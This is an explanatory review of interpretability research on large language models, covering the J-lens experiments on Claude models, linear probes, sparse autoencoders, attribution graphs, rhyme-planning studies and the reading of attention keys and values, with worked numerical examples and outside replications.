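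Nanda also points out that a J-lens restricted to effects on the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens in the numerical comparisons. Most of the full J-lens's measured advantage therefore comes from counting effects on later tokens. He reports the inventors' reply that even the restricted version gives visibly better readings in the earlier layers, where the comparisons may not capture the difference.

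### Holding a topic in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model wrote the sentence and nothing about fruit. The researchers applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" close behind. "Fruit", "thinking" and "imagery" also ranked high in the intermediate layers. In the last few layers, the reading switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

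When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the reading at "ook" went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", and then to "seven" at higher layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that none of this arithmetic appears in the output.

The citrus result is weaker evidence than it looks for a model's ability to hold a topic in mind on request. The target almost never ranked first in the reading when the prompt didn't mention it. But it ranked first on most trials when the prompt mentioned the topic without any instruction, and an instruction to concentrate on the topic raised the rate only a little. Telling the model not to think about the topic gave about the same rate as a mention alone. Only calling the topic irrelevant to the task brought the rate clearly below that. The arithmetic result is harder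 to explain as an echo of the prompt, which contained the sum but neither "nine" nor "seven".

### A word injected on the user's turn

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote a user message telling the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations, and asking what it detected. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected something and let the model fill in the word, which was most likely to be "elephant". The J-lens also gave "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, which suggested that the reply was drawing on activations there.

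To test this, they added the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", to the residual stream at the positions of the user's turn. In most trials, the model then named the injected word as the thought it had detected. It did not write that word earlier in its reply. The vector had a strong effect only when the model had to name the thought.

The text of the user's message was the same with and without the injection, so the information about lightning reached the reply through attention, from positions the model had processed before it began to write. To find the attention heads that carry this information, Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights to pick heads in the middle layers that copy J-lens vectors strongly from one position to another without scrambling them. Disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model named the injected word from 54%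 to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

These heads also matter in ordinary text. Disabling the selected heads left 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readings still in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when random heads were disabled. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The heads therefore affect the readings much more than the immediate prediction, as one would expect if much of the information they move helps predict later text.

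Nobody has to inject a judgement for one to appear on the user's turn. In one prompt, the user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has asked anything, the J-lens read "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg it read "safe" and "safely". Gurnee and colleagues ran the same prompts through the base model, the version that has learned to predict text but has not gone through the later training that makes it an assistant. There the reading was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The later training had apparently led the model to assess the user's situation while still reading the message. (Anthropic also uses such readings in safety tests.)

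### The J-space

Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's J-lens score. In the toy model, the vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0), for "cat" (0, 1, 0) and for "fish" (0, 0, 1). The J-space at a layer is the set of all weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

The limit on the number of J-lens vectors matters because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unlimited combinations could represent practically any activation. With a limit of one vector, the toy model's J-space would consist of three half-lines. The closest point to h = (2, 0, 1) would be (2, 0, 0), on the half-line for "dog". That point would be the J-space part of h, and (0, 0, 1) would be the rest.

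To test whether a model uses the words a lens reads from an activation, Gurnee and colleagues swap two of them. They measure how much of the activation lies along each word's J-lens vector, then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. In the toy example, swapping "dog" and "cat" turns (2, 0, 1) into (0, 2, 1), which the J-lens reads as "cat".

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" at the colon before the answer. When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for fourteen categories, always swapping in a word that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. The new word reached the top five on 88% of trials.

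That success is partly guaranteed, because a J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model say a certain word. A fairer test starts from a representation found without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, roughly its squared length. When both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping in the J-space part brought the new word into the top five on 59% of trials, and swapping in the rest did so on 5%. The 5% disappeared when they prevented the swap from affecting the relevant J-lens directions in later layers. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems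 to have little influence on whether it can name the concept.

### Words used in reasoning

A model might need a direction to say a word but not use that direction to reason. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested questions with an unstated middle step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the answer that matched the swapped-in word became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

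The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping either the middle step or the answer at different depths. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, so the model appears to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

They also repeated the split into two parts, using vectors for the middle step derived from other prompts about the same concept. On 90 questions, the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% is well above the 5% in the naming experiment, but it fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values. The drop indicates that most of the remainder's effect still passes through the J-space in later layers.

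In longer calculations, the results of the steps appear in order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. At the final position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens reading at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

The same J-lens vector can also affect the answers to several questions. Swapping "France" with "China" gave "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language and "Asia" for the continent. Such swaps were less reliable over a wider range of material, producing the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. They tended to fail where the original word was only weakly present in the activation, and did worst with number words.

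In a stronger test, Gurnee and colleagues erased the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. The heaviest version brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps substituted for the erased vectors.

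### What the J-lens misses

A J-lens reading can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in material a model is asked to process) appears as two separate words. The list also doesn't show how the concepts relate. A researcher who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell whether the model has connected the number to the animal.

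Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to avoid the first problem. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word itself. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages, then adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguishes those passages from the others. The template lens read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It worked about equally well for middle steps one to four tokens long, while the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer prematurely in early layers, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

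In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. J describes an average effect on the final layer, and this approximation could break down across so many layers. They place the useful range between about layer 38 and layer 92. Above that range, the reading turns into the next token. Some readings within the range also make no sense to people, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

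Even in the useful layers, the J-space part explains at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but many correspond to near-synonyms or words on one theme. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of the preceding words appeared anywhere in the readings at a given comma, and only one or two at any single layer. The model can still attend back to the words missing from the readings.

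Some information that the model uses doesn't appear in the list of words. A model continuing text of a fixed width has to track how many characters are in the line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage.

A word in the reading can also be correct but have no effect on what the model does in a given task. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. When researchers swapped it with "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

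### Commentary and replications

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, thought the early evidence for a workspace was incomplete. They argue that a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the brain's workspace or stays out, and they asked for a test of whether the model behaves similarly.

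Gurnee and colleagues responded by mixing the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache had also objected that 25 concepts seemed like too many for a workspace with limited capacity, and they think the later experiments with word lists show a handful of coherent ideas. Four other reviewers, led by Patrick Butlin of the research organisation Eleos AI, point out that the paper gives no evidence of the separate specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect.

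Nanda is less interested in the comparison with the brain. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and regards the J-lens as a useful but noisy approximation of that memory. He expects the lens to miss important things and give many false positives, so he would use it to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and test them by other means.

Nanda and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 texts to compute J. Swapping the word the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction, and instructions to hold a topic in mind had moderate success. The lens also showed the intermediate steps in translation and typing-error tasks. The results on arithmetic and couplets did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to a possible mistake in the experiment or to a weaker model. Another possible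 reason for the couplet result is that Ma and Rui found that the earlier Qwen3 models do not use the rhyme information at the newline, so a lens applied there may show little.

The two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answers directly always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because pairs such as France and Paris may share a general direction for "French". The model could then add "French" to "capital city" without taking two steps in sequence. The difference in depth that Gurnee and colleagues measured is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for Qwen.

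Informal replications on smaller open models have also had mixed results. Most of the main findings were reproduced on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, but on GPT-2 the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and leave open whether small ones have anything like a J-space. Nanda's team needed only four texts and about an hour on eight graphics processors to compute J for an open model with 397 billion parameters. Anyone can try the method on open models at Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools and uses the spider question as its example.

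Qwen's vocabulary also includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, so the J-lens can show phrases as well as words. Nanda's team noticed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in readings at ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and isolated lines of verse. They appeared mostly at punctuation and newlines, and in a poem the words "song" and "poem" appeared shortly after them. When the team subtracted the vectors for these tokens, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. Given the line "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of explaining the joke. Nanda calls the result preliminary because the team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent, and because subtracting a vector can damage a model in other ways. He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent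 the same ideas but lack single tokens that the J-lens could use to show them.

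## Reading a vector as learned features and tracing them across positions

A feature can be a direction for a concept that has no token of its own, such as "a name that follows the word Aunt", whereas a lens reading is limited to concepts that do. Researchers find these directions either by choosing a property and training a probe to detect it, or by training a network that learns a large set of directions by itself.

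### Linear probes

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps w · h + b to a value p between 0 and 1. To detect French, a researcher collects activations from French and other texts and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the French ones and close to 0 for the rest. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) gives p = σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the probe classifies it as French.

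A probe can also choose among many answers, with one row of weights for each. Ma and Rui trained a separate rhyme probe of this kind for each layer and position on 1,000 couplets, then tested the probes on 200 others. In Gemma-3, the largest advantage of the newline over the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Probes pick up anything that correlates with the label in the training data. Ma and Rui used couplets written by a Claude model and acknowledge that regularities in its verse could have inflated the scores. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme example of a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead even though the model does no planning. A probe also detects only the property it was trained on, so a probe for French would not reveal that a French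 message contains a threat.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to choose a property. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and training adjusts all the weights to minimise

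|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. (Implementations keep the directions at a fixed length, or the network could escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.)

Suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has learned three features: "France" along (1, 0), "food" along (0, 1) and "wine" along (0.6, 0.8). "France" at strength 1.3 and "food" at 1.6 exactly rebuild the activation (1.3, 1.6). "Wine" alone, at strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.6) = 0.29 for the first option and 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21 for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards using "wine" alone, despite the small error.

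The example has more features than dimensions, as real SAEs do. Researchers think models represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons and each neuron involved in many concepts. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time, and the penalty is based on that assumption.

The SAE outputs numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest, and often check which vocabulary tokens its direction promotes through the unembedding. A language model can draft the labels, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, generally found human labels more reliable. (Researchers have also trained SAEs on keys and values, and used them in safety audits.)

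### Attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are present at a position but not where they came from. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace the influence of one feature on another, including features at different positions. They use a relative of the SAE called a transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

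To build a graph for one prompt, researchers do the following:

1. Run the model and record the active features at every position, along with the attention weights of every head.
2. Substitute the transcoder's features for the feed-forward blocks (also known as MLPs), and add an error term wherever the features fail to rebuild a block's output. With these terms included, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
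3. Hold the attention weights fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. Only additions and multiplications by constants then remain between one feature and the next, so a single number can express the direct influence.
4. Work backwards from the output token, and discard features and connections with little influence. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
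5. Group features that play similar roles, and label the groups by hand.
6. Suppress or strengthen the groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s → t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4, and a head at a later position gives the position of "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. The head transforms the feature's vector as it carries it across, and the dot product of the result with the input weights of a "Texas" feature is 0.6. The influence through this head is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If other features add 0.9 and an error term adds 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 2.4 in total, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

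In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another that skipped "Texas". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

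### Why a head attends to a position

A graph built with fixed attention weights shows what a head carried between two positions but not why it attended there. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph connects "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the output. That connection is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model found that name rather than some other word, which is the interesting question.

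In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recover some of this missing information. Queries and keys both come from the residual stream, so SAEs can break an attention score down by feature. If they split the stream at the receiving position into features with directions uₘ and strengths fₘ, and the stream at the supplying position into features with directions vₙ and strengths gₙ, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

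score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (uₘW_Q) · (vₙW_K)

plus terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations drew the head's attention.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed two steps. At "Sally", heads whose queries respond to first names matched keys for titles such as "Aunt" and copied the information that this was an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads had queries for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular, which matched the keys at "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those keys, in the 3 to 10% of heads most involved, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The word "Sally" was still in the text, so the model had been using information stored at that position to find it.

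When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour back to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. The researchers had expected Haiku to retrieve the colour of bananas and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct.

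Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to a connection. Information can pass between features several layers apart through a huge number of chains of heads, so they use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to make each connection span only one layer. The drawback is that influence through the feed-forward blocks is no longer linear, and the result may hold only for the prompt studied.

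The method explains attention scores but only partly explains attention weights, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word largely because something lowered the scores of the other words, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand. The method can also leave a feature's origin unclear. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature at "1945", but error terms obscured what other positions had contributed to that feature.

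### The rhyme-planning study

The best-known result from attribution graphs is about a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a final word that fit both the sense and the rhyme.

In the graph for "rabbit", features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes ending in "eet", "it" or "et". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then influenced a feature at the end of the second line that promotes saying "rabbit".

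Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the planned words and rhymes, and by adding features for others. Both changed the probabilities for the last word. They also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. This had an effect only at the newline.

The stored rhyme word also influenced the words before it. The graph for "like", in the middle of the line, contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for making a comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. They resampled the whole line 500 times in each of these experiments, and its structure changed to suit the new ending.

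The researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

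The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder lacks features for many words, or the model doesn't always plan. The features don't show which explanation is right, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because neither the model nor its transcoder is public.

### The same test on open models

Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a shorter distance with transcoders for Qwen3. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a prompt about someone who handles financial records activates features for "accountant" at the word "is". These feed into features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. In models that had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers froze all other features, so the "accountant"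 features raise the score of "an" mostly through other features. On couplets, the researchers found features that track the rhyme but no sign that these shape the rest of the line.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the test of different positions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word's feature worked at only one position in each setup, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word. Random features also had their largest effects there, though these were much smaller. An effect so close to the output is compatible with improvisation. When the model had to write a whole line and Jacopin added the feature at the newline, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change.

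Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. Replacing the newline's entire activation avoids this problem, but it moved the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation. The models are far smaller than Haiku, though Ma and Rui's newline swaps also failed in much larger ones.

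A much simpler intervention gave similar results across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

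Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, which seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Adding a vector at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model treats as the end of that line, and the model could then find a matching rhyme later. Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply a new final word. The new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, which shows that the rhyme had shaped the earlier words in the line. It doesn't show that the model had chosen a particular word at the newline.

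### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. A trained reader can spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but testing it takes longer.

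The error terms are one reason for the failures. The Haiku transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7% on a normalised scale. Without error terms, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call the part that the features miss "dark matter". When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual inputs like this one.

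A real feature can have a misleading label. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" because of the text that tended to follow it. When they checked it against 10,000 sums, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could test every case in arithmetic, but researchers can't list every case for a feature labelled "deception".

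A concept can also split into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders rebuilt activations more accurately but made the splitting worse. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it takes more work, and the researcher's expectations can influence the groups.

Ordinary graphs also leave out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku made up an answer may require knowing why those features were inactive.

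Finally, the transcoder may produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. Each of its features can write to many layers, so a single feature may replace a long series of steps that the original model carries out across layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the model and its substitute responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones on the original model.

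### Whether to keep using learned features

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its graphs, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would put less work into SAEs. In its tests, linear probes had done better than SAE features at detecting harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described cross-layer transcoders as a stepping stone and did not expect them to be the best tool in the long run.

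Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for building graphs on open models, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. By 2026, however, researchers had simpler ways to study the questions that the graphs had raised. In their steering study, Maar and colleagues, including Nanda, object to the amount of computation transcoders need, since training one for even a modest model takes days on a high-end graphics processor. Ma and Rui used only probes and swaps, and Anthropic's J-lens needs no learned set of features.

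Results from transcoders can also depend heavily on which one a researcher uses. Jacopin tested the same rhyme in Qwen3-0.6B with two transcoders. The best intervention raised the target word's probability to about 0.9% with one and about 0.00015% with the other. Changing a single added feature could make a large difference too. A failure to steer the model may therefore be due to a poor feature set rather than the model itself.

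Jacopin earlier argued for transcoders in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). Six simpler methods failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, and adding transcoder features succeeded. But the features worked only at the last token before the rhyme, and Jacopin later corrected the paper to say that the newline has no causal effect in these models. Maar and colleagues steered rhymes with plain averages, so transcoders aren't necessary for steering rhymes in general.

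Lindsey and colleagues make a better argument for continuing to work with learned features. Researchers use a probe or a steering vector to test an idea they already have, and Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with the idea will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more complex. Maar and colleagues knew to try the newline because a graph of Haiku had pointed to it, even though the researchers who made the graph had expected the model to improvise. For a known property, such as whether a request is harmful, a probe takes fewer resources and has often been more accurate. Learned features are more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, provided they test what they find on the model itself.

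## Reading the keys and values themselves

Researchers mostly apply lenses, probes and learned features to the residual stream, but later positions receive only the keys and values computed from it. These methods can therefore detect information that is present at a position but that no attention head passes on.

For example, a residual stream might hold four numbers, h = (3, 1, 0, 2), on axes for "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird". The logit lens ranks "cat" first and "bird" second. If a head's value matrix keeps only the first and third numbers, the head passes on (3, 0), and would do the same if h were (3, −5, 0, 9). Later positions therefore get no information about "bird" from this head, however high the logit lens ranks it.

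Real value matrices mix the coordinates instead of picking some out, but they have the same limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's eight key-value heads produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 value dimensions from a residual stream of 4,096. At least 3,072 independent directions in the stream therefore have no effect on that layer's values, apart from a small effect through the rescaling before each block. The values are narrower than the stream because attention heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. GPT-2's heads don't share them, so their combined values are as wide as the stream and could in principle preserve all of it, though no single head's values could.

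A direction that one layer's value matrices drop stays in the residual stream, and a later layer's different matrices may pass it on. The feed-forward block may also turn it into something that a later head passes on. Content fails to reach later positions only if neither that layer nor any layer above it transmits the content in any form, and a reading at one layer isn't enough to establish that.

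*AnchorKV* (2026) saves memory by storing the residual stream at a few layers and recomputing the keys and values from it. In its example of an eight-layer model, storing the stream at the inputs of two layers is enough to restore all eight layers' caches exactly. But the residual stream can't be recovered from one head's value, since a value of (3, 0) is compatible with any second and fourth number in the stream.

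Some models further limit the information passed between positions by using multi-head latent attention. Tarasov and colleagues describe this method, which caches one compressed vector per token in each layer and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it. If that vector were (3, 0) in the toy model, no head in the layer could recover "bird". Having a single vector helps researchers because it contains everything the layer's rebuilt keys and values can convey about a position.

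### Reading a value

A value vector has fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so researchers can't apply the unembedding to it directly. They first multiply the value v by the head's output matrix W_O. The result, vW_O, is what the head would add to the residual stream at a later position if it gave that value its full attention. Researchers can then apply a lens to vW_O as they would to any other residual vector.

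In the toy model, suppose W_O turns the first number of a value into twice that amount of "dog" and the second into "bird". The value (3, 0) then becomes (0, 6, 0, 0), which the lens decodes as "dog". The lens decoded the residual stream at the earlier position as "cat". Both readings are correct, but only "dog" describes what a later position receives from this head.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested this on GPT-2 medium with 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. They used the logit lens to list the top 50 words for each head's output, then counted how many also appeared in the lists for the attention block's output, the layer's output and the model's final prediction. When they applied the lens without W_O, they found no relationship. With W_O, the overlap increased with depth, then fell somewhat in the last layers. They conclude that the numbers in a value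 are coefficients that set how much of each row of W_O the head adds, so they have no meaning in the vocabulary by themselves.

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", a value stored at "Japan" read as something close to the answer, "Tokyo". Of the two largest head outputs in the same layer, one read as "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other as "cities". The lens gave "Tokyo" a probability below 1% before this attention block and 25% after it.

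Most heads contribute little to such a result. Only the few heads with the largest outputs shared much vocabulary with their attention block, and the values with the highest attention weights matched their head's output best. The lowest-ranked words can matter too. In a prompt where the answer was "Mary", that word ranked last in the whole vocabulary for one head in GPT-2 small, which means the head was lowering the correct answer's score.

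These results come from small models released in 2019, and overlapping word lists don't show that the model used those words. Grouped-query attention, which GPT-2 doesn't use, makes values more complicated to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, four attention heads share each stored value but have separate output matrices, so each value has four readings, one per head.

### Reading a key

A key delivers no content. It only affects how strongly later positions attend to the position that holds it, so reading a key means finding the queries that match it. The score, before scaling, is the dot product of a query xᵢW_Q with a key kⱼ, and the same number results from comparing xᵢ with the key mapped back through the query matrix:

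(xᵢW_Q) · kⱼ = xᵢ · (kⱼW_Qᵀ)

The vector kⱼW_Qᵀ has the same dimension as the residual stream. For the head to attend to position j from a later position, the residual stream at that later position must contain this vector's direction.

Suppose a head's key and query matrices both keep the second and fourth numbers. From h = (3, 1, 0, 2) the head computes the key (1, 2), which maps back to (0, 1, 0, 2). A later position with the stream (0, 0, 0, 3), which reads as "bird", gets a score of 6 with this key. A later position with (5, 0, 5, 0), which contains only "cat" and "fish", gets 0. So the key marks its position as relevant to later positions whose streams contain "bird". Because the softmax turns scores into relative weights, researchers should compare a key with the others in the same text.

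Kamath and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation, with pairs of features, on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a conceptual review, treats keys as roles, such as the subject of a sentence, and values as whatever fills those roles.

Rotary position encoding makes keys harder to read. The model divides each key and query into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the position. For example, if a pair rotates by 30 degrees per position and the key's content in that pair is (1, 0), the rotated pair is (0, 1) at position 3 and (−1, 0) at position 6. Identical content therefore produces different rotated keys at different positions, and a probe trained on the rotated keys would have to learn to ignore the difference.

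Researchers know the angles, so they can undo the rotation, but which queries match a key still depends on how far apart the two are. For example, a query with (1, 0) in that pair scores 1 against the key if the two are at the same position, and 0 if they are three positions apart. Values have neither problem, since the model never rotates them.

### What compression shows about structure

Engineers have studied keys and values more than interpretability researchers have, because the cache that stores them takes up so much memory. Their measurements show how the information is arranged, but not what the vectors mean.

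Krishnan and Schulz (2026), in *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, examined caches from Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B for passages of 1,024 tokens. They measured how many basic patterns must be combined to rebuild the cache. In one middle layer of Mistral, rebuilding the keys to within 10% took 225 patterns across the 1,024 positions, while the values took 576. Across the 128 dimensions of a head, the keys took 100 patterns and the values 126. At equal storage, the error for values was typically about 2.4 times the error for keys.

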